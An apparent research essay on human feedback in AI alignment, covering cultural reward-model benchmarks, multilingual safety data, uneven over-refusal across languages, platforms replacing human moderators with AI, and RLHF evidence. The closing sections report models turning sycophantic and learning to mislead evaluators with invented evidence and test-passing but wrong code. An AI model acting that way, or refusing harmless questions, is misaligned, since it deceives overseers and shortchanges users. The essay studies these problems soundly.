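Gaps in a reward model's cultural knowledge carry over to the chatbots trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that measures this knowledge with 8,576 questions in ten languages, covering everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. For each question, the reward model has to pick the culturally correct answer from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

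The questions came from sources such as the Cultural Atlas and the World Values Survey, and language models wrote the answers. For a question about Chinese table manners, for example, a strong model would write the correct answer from a reliable description of Chinese customs, and other models would write the wrong answers from descriptions of American or Mexican customs. GPT-4o translated many of the questions, and three human annotators corrected the wording and facts.

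Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose chatbot, was the best judge, scoring 76.5%, just ahead of GPT-4.1. The best conventional reward model, which produces only a score, came fifth with 73%. Some small judging models built for reasoning scored only 37% to 41% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute these low scores to training mainly on mathematics and code, which is consistent with the lack of cultural content in reasoning data.

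Models did worst on values and best on safety, where most scored around 80%. The safety questions came from collections of toxic language, so a good score mainly shows that a model can recognise abuse in several languages, not that it would catch the advice about tap water.

Zhang and colleagues report that reward models did better in languages with more data, but the models' scores are hard to compare across languages. Qwen3-235B scored 79.8% in Thai and 71.5% in English, and its three lowest scores were in Arabic, English and Spanish. Those three languages had twice as many questions about values, the hardest subject, so the mix of questions may explain the ranking better than a shortage of data.

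The researchers also altered some answers to see what the scores depended on. They either changed the custom an answer described, or kept the custom and removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentence or switched its language. The best reward models' scores changed mostly when the custom changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so these models might lower an answer's score for omitting "in China" but not for describing the wrong custom.

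These weaknesses appear to carry over to chatbots trained with the reward models. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, then tested the copies on cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results. Scores on a general benchmark translated from English explained less than 10%, so a developer who relied on translated tests could easily choose the wrong reward model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 17 reward models differed in many other ways and GPT-4o graded the answers.

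More relevant training data can quickly improve a judge. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down cultural criteria before judging, and its score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. When they retrained an existing judge of the same size on comparable data without the new method, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data. Some of that data may have resembled the test, since the same team put together both the test and part of the training set.

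### How far AI judges agree with people about culture

CARB's value depends on whether its "correct" answers are correct. Three student annotators checked 200 sets of answers for each culture. They could hardly have come from all ten cultures, so they used reference material and machine translation into languages they knew. They mostly checked whether an answer matched a document, and a Jordanian reader might still find a matching answer odd.

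| Who judged | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the sample | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4, on the sample | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4, on the full benchmark | 65% | 85% |

Zhang and colleagues say in their main text that agreement was over 80%, but their detailed figures support this only for wrong answers. People and GPT-4 both found it easier to reject a wrong custom than to confirm a right one. The 65% figure probably means that GPT-4 accepted only about two thirds of the answers the benchmark counts as correct. It can't measure agreement with people, because nobody judged the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues don't break the figures down by subject, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 was less reliable on values than on idioms.

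Cohere's tagging model had a similar difficulty. When three people judged what kind of cultural content, if any, an item had, their agreement with one another was only 0.24 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the language. The model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. On the more concrete question of whether an item referred to a particular place, the model's agreement with the majority was at least 0.85 in every language except Korean. As with the clinicians who rated replies about suicide, vague questions seem to cause much of the disagreement, and replacing the model with a person would not remove it.

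### Safety data from native speakers

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write requests that could lead a chatbot to do harm. The writers marked the harm in each request as global, if people anywhere would recognise it, or local, if recognising it takes knowledge of a culture or its history.

One Filipino request was for reasons why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, so a chatbot that listed reasons would be defending their exclusion. A reader who didn't know this might take the request for a clumsy question about schools.

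The writers produced 7,419 requests and marked 34% of them as local. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. If those proportions are typical, a developer who tested only for universally recognised harms would miss much of what local people consider dangerous.

The researchers then used some of the requests to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They took 100 from each of the six languages the model could handle, which left out Filipino and therefore the question about the Badjao. A second model rephrased these 600 requests to make several thousand. Two models answered each one, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The resulting 5,457 comparisons made up about 15% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary tasks.

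The researchers' preferred method reduced harmful replies by 54.7%, so a model that gave 20 harmful replies to 100 requests would give about 9 after training. Harmful replies fell by at least 37% in every language. On ordinary tasks, the trained model won 71% of comparisons with the original.

Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, 11.6 percentage points more than training on global harms alone did. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, but by less. Perhaps a model that has learned to recognise a veiled insult can easily recognise an open threat. If the result holds for larger models, money spent on local examples would also protect users elsewhere.

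The experiment shows that a small amount of human work can make a large difference, but it doesn't show that native speakers had to do it, because none of the training mixtures replaced the native speakers' requests with translations of English ones. GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred answers used in training. It also judged which of the trained model's replies were harmful, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones. If GPT-4 missed a local insult, it could have rewarded a bad reply in training and passed the same kind of reply in the test.

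### What safety training costs in other languages

Safety training can also make a model less useful by teaching it to refuse or hedge when a harmless question sounds dangerous. A standard example is asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether this loss of usefulness is greater for people who write in languages other than English.

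They compared four safety-trained models with altered copies that no longer tended to refuse. Such a copy is made by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and removing it from the weights, without further training. Both versions answered 300 harmless questions of this kind in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers define safety cost as the rate at which the altered copy wins, so 50% means the two versions are equally helpful. They also measured how often the safety-trained models gave unsafe replies to dangerous requests.

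| Model | Average safety cost compared with English | The same, for answers of similar length | Unsafe replies in English | Unsafe replies in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.3 points higher | 13.3 higher | 5.4% | 3.5–8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.9 higher | 8.0 higher | 6.7% | 3.2–9.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 higher | 0.4 lower | 7.9% | 8.9–16.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.3 lower | 5.9 lower | 6.7% | 3.5–10.2% |

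Yoon and colleagues conclude that the "cost" of safety training is consistently higher for people who use languages other than English, but only two of the four models' results support this. Gemma's average cost was about 17% in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge still preferred the safety-trained version in every language on average, but by a smaller margin outside English.

For those two models, the penalty was mostly limited to questions that sound dangerous. On ordinary questions, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Much of the loss came from answers that did not refuse outright but gave fewer practical steps and less detail. For example, when asked how much ibuprofen is too much, a model might tell a Thai speaker only to see a doctor, but also give an English speaker the daily limit. Counting refusals or testing for harmful replies would not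 reveal this difference.

Unsafe replies were not consistently more common outside English. Llama had almost no extra cost, but it gave unsafe replies about twice as often in Vietnamese and Arabic as in English. Qwen2.5 gave fewer unsafe replies in Arabic and Thai than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's low cost to safety training that doesn't work in other languages. That explanation looks weak, because Qwen3's rate of unsafe replies was 7% in Arabic and 6.7% in English. Only its rate in Korean, just over 10%, stood out.

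Three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, checked about 100 of the judge's decisions in their own language. Cohen's kappa between volunteer and judge was 0.63 to 0.66 in all three languages. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. This is reassuring for Korean and Chinese, but nobody did the same check in Arabic, Vietnamese or Thai. The questions were also translations from English, so the judge had to recognise a helpful answer but seldom needed knowledge of local customs.

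### Missing feedback or missing text

A model and an altered copy of it learned from the same pretraining data, so comparing them largely controls for a shortage of text in a given language. If the model is bad at Thai, both versions will be. The penalties for Gemma and Qwen2.5 therefore probably come from safety training rather than a shortage of text. But safety training can use human labels, AI labels or both, and the companies keep their methods private, so the comparison can't show whether more human raters would have helped.

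Llama gave unsafe replies 8.9% of the time in Thai and 12.7% of the time in Chinese. Yoon and colleagues class Chinese as a high-resource language and Thai as a low-resource one, so the amount of available text can't easily explain the difference. Thai is the only one of the five other languages that Llama officially supports, which suggests that deliberate work on a language matters more, although Meta may have added Thai text as well as Thai feedback.

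Yoon and colleagues also ran a small controlled experiment, training two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One version received 20,000 more ordinary examples in the same languages, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety data made the model less helpful on dangerous-sounding questions in English but not in the other languages.

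So the effects of English safety training carry over unevenly to other languages. However, this experiment measured only helpfulness on harmless questions, and the protection might have carried over better than the side effects. The Cohere experiment can't test this because its safety data covered all six languages from the start. Neither study compared English safety data with the same amount of safety data from native speakers, which would most directly test whether transfer from English can replace them.

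The controlled experiment left out Korean because the small models often wrote it badly. The researchers attribute this to the small models rather than the language, since the released Qwen3 writes Korean normally. Raters would be of little use for a model with this problem until it learned to write properly, because they would mostly be choosing between two garbled replies.

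## Records of companies that cut human review

Social media companies' experience with content moderation shows what happens when a company removes people from an AI system the public already uses, which experiments on small models can't show. Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. Software finds most of the suspicious posts, and human reviewers check many of them. In March 2020, the pandemic sent reviewers home while the software kept running. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on human review, because the reviewers left for reasons unrelated to how well the software worked. Five years later, Meta began deliberately replacing its reviewers.

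### YouTube's extra removals in 2020

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how review usually works. Software flags a video, a reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules, and the decision helps train the software. Reviewers also protect creators by clearing millions of flagged videos every quarter.

With far fewer reviewers at work, YouTube let its software remove more videos on its own, knowing that some of them would break no rules. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have been accurate but would have left more harmful videos online.

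YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months, according to Tubefilter (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. YouTube said total removals more than doubled, which is consistent with TheWrap's first-quarter figure of 5.6 million but not with Tubefilter's 6.1 million.

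According to Google's *Transparency Report*, creators can appeal a removal, and a human reviews the appeal. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50% (MyJoyOnline, 2020). Google (2022) gives figures for a more typical quarter two years later.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
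| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 0.5% |

The software's error rate was probably between 1.4% and 50%. The 50% covers only creators who thought they had a case and appealed, so it probably overstates how often the software was wrong. The 1.4% almost certainly understates it, because it counts every uncontested removal as correct.

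Many creators had little reason to appeal. Three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, and YouTube had mostly stopped giving strikes (channel penalties) for removals that no person had reviewed. If 10% of the uncontested removals were mistakes, YouTube would have wrongly removed nearly 1.3 million videos, or about 11% of the total. Neither figure counts harmful videos that stayed online.

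Creators appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but won twice as often in the second. Unless the people judging the appeals had become more lenient, the software was probably making more mistakes than the usual combination of software and reviewers, though the size of the increase is less certain.

YouTube reached the same conclusion and was bringing reviewers back by September. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's story, which reports that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules.

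Mohan thought people were especially useful for nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. But hateful or abusive videos made up only 0.7% of removals in that quarter, and harassment 0.9%, while child safety and spam accounted for 62%. The totals are therefore very weak evidence about the subjects on which YouTube thought it most needed people.

The 87% rise in removals in the second quarter of 2020 is measured against the first quarter, when YouTube removed unusually few videos. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos between April and June 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals in the same months of 2020 were 27% higher.

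### Facebook and Instagram's missing removals

Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month, but it acted on fewer posts in some of the most serious categories. *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (Facebook, 2020) gives the figures for the first half of 2020, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) gives those for the third quarter.

| Posts acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
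|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | – |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,000 | 1 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
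| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, blamed the falls on the shortage of reviewers. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), he explains that Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation and to improve the software that finds copies of them.

In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), he also says that reviewers couldn't look at such graphic material at home with other people around, so the company had to bring a small number back into offices. Most reviewers were working again by August, but from home. Part of the fall therefore came from where reviewers were working rather than how many Facebook had.

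Once a reviewer has rejected an image, software can remove identical copies, so one human decision can take down many posts. If each decision led to the removal of nine copies as well as the original, losing 100 decisions would lower the total by 1,000 posts. A drop in the total may therefore exaggerate how many human decisions were lost, and a single widely copied video could noticeably change a quarterly figure.

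On Instagram, the two most serious categories returned to their earlier levels in the third quarter. A fall followed by a recovery is better evidence than a fall alone, because two coincidences are less likely than one. But Facebook said that it still had fewer reviewers than usual and that its detection software had improved, so the recovery may not have been due to reviewers alone.

The decline on Facebook itself is harder to interpret. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that the company had acted on 5 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019. That number had already dropped by two thirds in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work for most of the quarter. The company later changed some of its 2020 figures for this category, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

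Mistaken removals were even harder to count. In the second quarter, Instagram offered no appeals and restored 70 of the roughly 389,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, or 0.02%. Facebook restored 533,000 of 8.7 million, or 6%. The digital rights group EFF attributes the gap to appeals, which it says Facebook still allowed, but it also reports that Facebook's 533,000 restorations didn't follow appeals. Rosen told journalists that staff had looked for patterns in users' complaints and restored posts where appropriate. Instagram probably restored so few posts because hardly anyone looked for mistakes.

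### Why removals can rise or fall

Moderation software usually gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule, and the company chooses the score above which it acts. This threshold matters less when human reviewers check the uncertain cases. Without reviewers, the company has to choose between wrongly acting on more permitted posts and missing more posts that break the rules.

Suppose software flags 1,000 posts. It flags 400 with high confidence, and 380 of those break the rules. It flags another 300 with medium confidence, of which 180 break the rules, and the last 300 with low confidence, of which 60 do.

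| What the company does | Posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Harmful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check all 1,000 | 620 | 0 | 0 |
| Software removes only the 400 it is confident about | 400 | 20 | 240 |
| Software removes all 1,000 | 1,000 | 380 | 0 |

The software is equally good in every row, but losing the reviewers can cut removals by 35% or raise them by 61%. YouTube moved towards the last row. Facebook moved towards the middle row on suicide and self-injury, because it kept leaving many of those decisions to reviewers it no longer had. Neither removal total alone shows how good the moderation was.

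The example supports the claim that quality falls when a company removes reviewers without replacing them, since both alternatives produce more mistakes than full review. However, it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Cautious software working alone makes 260 mistakes (middle row), so reviewers who misjudged more than 26% of the posts would do worse.

### What else changed in 2020

Lockdown changed what people posted and how long they spent online, so companies were moderating different material after March than before. A French journalist asked Rosen whether removals of hate speech had risen simply because there was more of it. Rosen credited better software, and Facebook had expanded its automatic detection in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese.

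Prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules, would be the best answer to the journalist's question. Facebook first published this figure for hate speech in November 2020, at 10 or 11 views in every 10,000, with no earlier figure for comparison. It had measured prevalence before for violent posts and adult nudity, but couldn't do so in the second quarter because it had given removals priority over measurement, so cutting human review also reduced the company's ability to measure the effects of the cut.

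The size of the cut is also unknown. When a reporter asked whether human review had fallen by half or by a third, Rosen said he had no exact numbers. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, in the middle of the period, although it adjusted the data to match.

The episode was also too short to test whether models drift without people. Rosen believed they would, and he had years of internal data and no obvious interest in exaggerating his labour costs. He described a cycle of continuing feedback in which reviewers' decisions train the software, and people keep it up to date with new slang, new trends and users who try to avoid detection. But the reviewers were away for only months, and the failures appeared in the first quarter without them, caused by missing decisions rather than by software that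 had gradually gone out of date.

### Meta's replacement of reviewers by language models

In 2020, EFF asked platforms to make their increased use of automation temporary. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) accepts in its title that this didn't happen.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside companies that supply reviewers, although RTÉ reports that some human reviewers would remain. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the suppliers include Accenture, and the new tools use large language models.

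The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, reports that language models replaced roughly half of all Meta's requests for human moderation in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. If models now handle half of the requests for one of those types, reaching 90% would cut the remaining human work on it by four fifths. The Financial Times expected this to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and said the models did better work.

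The 2020 cut left the earlier software without a second check. Meta has instead given that check to another model, much as developers do when they use AI labels in training.

Meta also trained its models on human reviewers' past decisions, but that doesn't establish how much more human judgment the models need. If reviewers regularly misread a Swahili insult, the models would probably learn the same mistake. If people make only a tenth of future decisions, Meta will have far fewer human-labelled examples of new insults. It could partly make up for this by choosing carefully which posts people still review.

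Meta used Google's Gemini for some of this work before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A company switching models can use its reviewers' decisions to train the new model or to compare the two models' mistakes. That gives Meta a reason to keep some reviewers even if the models are better on average.

### Meta's tests and its employees' accounts

Meta says that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. If both figures are right, the systems must be better than people at distinguishing violations from innocent posts. Lowering the threshold for removal would also catch more violations, but it would normally remove more innocent posts as well.

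Outsiders can't check these results because Meta's statement omits which posts it tested, who decided the correct answers and how the results varied by language. The significance of the results also depends on the human reviewers in the comparison, since beating contractors who have seconds to judge each post would be much less impressive than beating reviewers with enough time and local knowledge. Meta gave the same two percentages in November 2026 as it had earlier in the year, so either the results hadn't changed or what it called its latest tests weren't new.

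Meta employees gave a much worse account of the company's content moderation in a Guardian story of 25 November 2026, which Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. They also said that some moderation teams had only two thirds or half of their former staff, and that users who lost a post or an account found it harder to reach anyone who could correct the mistake, even if they knew someone at the company.

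Meta's average and the employees' complaint could both be accurate. Suppose the company tests 900 decisions in English and 100 in Swahili.

| Who decides | Mistakes in English | Mistakes in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Language models | 62 | 25 | 87 |

The models make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but two and a half times as many in Swahili. A breakdown by language would settle the matter, and Meta surely has the data to produce one. In its reply to the Guardian, Meta denied political bias and repeated its averages, but didn't answer the complaint about languages.

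The employees' testimony also has weaknesses. They were anonymous and had watched colleagues lose their jobs, and satisfied employees seldom contact newspapers. Staff who handle complaints see the system's failures but not its routine successes. A former Meta trainer has similarly argued in public that human reviewers remain essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). Such people are well placed to describe the kinds of mistakes these systems make, but not to say how common those mistakes are.

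The Guardian also reported that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. The group counts only cases that come to its attention, so the rise could reflect more mistakes by Meta, but also greater awareness of the group or political events that led to more disputes. The accounts are also a tiny, non-random sample of Meta's users.

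The timing doesn't clearly fit either. Language models had taken over half of the requests for human review by the end of 2025, the year with the low count. Meta announced the newer systems in March 2026, halfway through the period with the high count. Half-yearly totals can't show whether takedowns jumped that month, though monthly counts might.

Meta's models probably match or beat its contractors on common decisions in widely used languages, and could plausibly do worse on rare or local ones. Both claims fit what researchers have found when testing AI judges across cultures. But the first relies on the company's word and the second on anonymous sources, so neither deserves much confidence.

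Meta's wider job cuts add little to this record. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) describes a restructuring plan called Project OT, in which executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May 2026 and then cancelled a second round. It declined to say which units the most drastic scenarios covered, so the plan can't be linked to particular moderation mistakes. However, Meta said the project also moved staff into priority work such as producing training data for its AI models.

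### TikTok's cuts to its safety teams

TikTok has reduced its moderation teams in several countries. More than 400 trust and safety employees left its London offices in 2025, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. In July 2026 the company announced about 300 job cuts in Ireland. In August, Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reported another 250 in the United States and the planned closure of the Nashville office in October. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported that dismissed moderators were fighting back by November.

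It is not certain that AI moderation caused TikTok's July job cuts. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (Lo, 2026) reports that the company didn't attribute them to AI. TikTok said it was centralising work in a few main offices, although it also promised to keep using new technology. *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) reports that TikTok also planned to create hundreds of specialist jobs in Dublin. It may be replacing general reviewers with fewer, more specialised ones.

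TikTok says that automated systems made 97% of its removals between January and April 2026, and that 99% of those automated removals happened before any user had reported the post. The 97% figure measures software's share of removals, not how well the software works. It would rise to 100% if TikTok dismissed every moderator and changed nothing else. It also leaves out everything the software missed.

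One moderator said that software trained to find weapons confuses hand gestures with guns, and that software trained to find blood reacts to stains on walls. In comments, users combine emojis into codes that the software doesn't recognise, and change the codes to avoid detection. These codes are a stronger reason to continue human work than the stains are, because users will keep inventing new ones, whereas a developer can probably fix the error with stains once by adding training images.

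TikTok distributes videos to moderators by language, not by region. Cutting moderators in Dublin can therefore affect people who speak their languages anywhere in the world, and a small language could lose most of its reviewers in one decision. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on science and technology, warned in November 2025 that the London cuts could put users at real risk. Her worry is reasonable, but none of these figures compares harmful videos or wrongful removals before and after the cuts.

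### Grok and the order of events

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks at first like a more direct case, because it cut data workers who trained a chatbot. In September 2025 it laid off about 500 data annotators, roughly a third of the team, and said that it would hire more specialists. Its chatbot, Grok, has had several notorious failures.

Two of Grok's best-known failures happened before xAI's September layoffs, so the layoffs can't have caused them. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI blamed the first on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and the second on a faulty update that changed how it answered posts. If xAI's explanations are right, a shortage of labels also had little to do with the failures, because a few lines of instructions overrode whatever annotators had taught the model.

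Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Unlike the failures in May and July, this one came after the layoffs, so they could have contributed to it. But xAI had also recently made it easier to edit images on X, and its rules on sexual content were looser than its competitors'. Either could have produced the same result even if xAI had kept all its annotators. Blaming the layoffs would require evidence that the dismissed workers had been labelling such requests and that Grok handled them worse after they left.

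### From moderation to chatbots

Moderation is most like chatbot safety when a model has to decide whether to help. A developer that can't afford to check borderline questions about medicines can make the chatbot refuse more of them, the equivalent of YouTube's choice, or answer more of them, which leaves more dangerous replies. Counting only harmful replies would make refusing more questions look like an improvement, and would not capture the kind of hidden downside that Yoon and colleagues found.

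Cutting moderators affects a platform sooner than cutting raters affects a released chatbot. Moderators decide about individual posts, so those decisions stop the day they leave. A released chatbot would still give the same answers the day after all its raters left. Moderators are more comparable to the people who read conversations that software has flagged, for example because a user may be suicidal. If those people left, some warnings would immediately go unread.

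Moderation probably also needs fresh human judgment more often than ordinary chatbot conversation does, because people who post banned material change their methods when the software catches them. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen is usually trying to be understood. Users who try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions are more comparable to people who post banned material, since they adapt too.

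Mistakes are also easier to see on a video platform. Creators know when their videos are removed and can ask for a person to review the decision, which is how YouTube came to reinstate 161,000 videos. The woman in Dar es Salaam might never learn that the advice about her tablets was wrong, and she would have no removal to appeal.

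## Evidence that human approval can make models worse

If the woman in Dar es Salaam gives a wrong answer a thumbs-up, she rewards a mistake she can't recognize. Paid raters often have the same problem. When checking answers would take too long, they prefer the one that looks right, so training a chatbot on more of their labels can make it more convincing without making it more accurate.

### When persuasion pays better than accuracy

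Suppose a chatbot answers correctly a share c of the time. Raters approve a share t of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1 - c)\,f$$

If half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 60% of its answers overall. Training can raise that figure by making more answers correct or by making the wrong ones more convincing. If raters start approving 65% of the wrong answers, overall approval rises to 72.5% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 72.5% through accuracy alone, the chatbot would have to get about 81% of its answers right.

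Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by t − f, the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. In the example, this gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15 during training as wrong answers become more convincing, so the model has less incentive to be correct. If raters can check answers easily, f stays near zero and approval is a good guide to whether an answer is correct.

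Here the person rating the chatbot is fooled, so new labels from similar raters would repeat the mistake. In ordinary overoptimisation, by contrast, the chatbot exploits errors in the reward model that a person could still spot.

### Labels that favour agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

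To find out whether human labels encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

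A second test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, the researchers generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the mistaken user and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they must have been misled by good writing rather than flattery. Ordinary sycophantic replies are less polished than these and would presumably fool fewer people.

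Labels are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and the training then increased some kinds but not others.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. The researchers, who worked at Meta, examined three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's, Meta's Community Alignment, and votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena.

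| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more with the user | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Share won by the more agreeable reply when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreeable replies was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But when users made false claims about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Higher stakes had no consistent effect, as the preference rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

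Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of the difference between datasets to who rated the replies and what the raters were asked to do. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies on an open website. Their explanation is plausible, but the questions and replies also differed, and the dataset that did best was Meta's own.

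The study audited labels without training a model on them, so it can't show how much harm the weak preference does. The analysis by Ferbach and colleagues implies that, in theory, small preferences can grow if a model trains repeatedly on the outputs people choose.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

The best-known evidence that RLHF can train models to mislead evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and write arguments for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the models' outputs from before and after the training.

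For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
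|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

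The reading results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. A chatbot trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound right.

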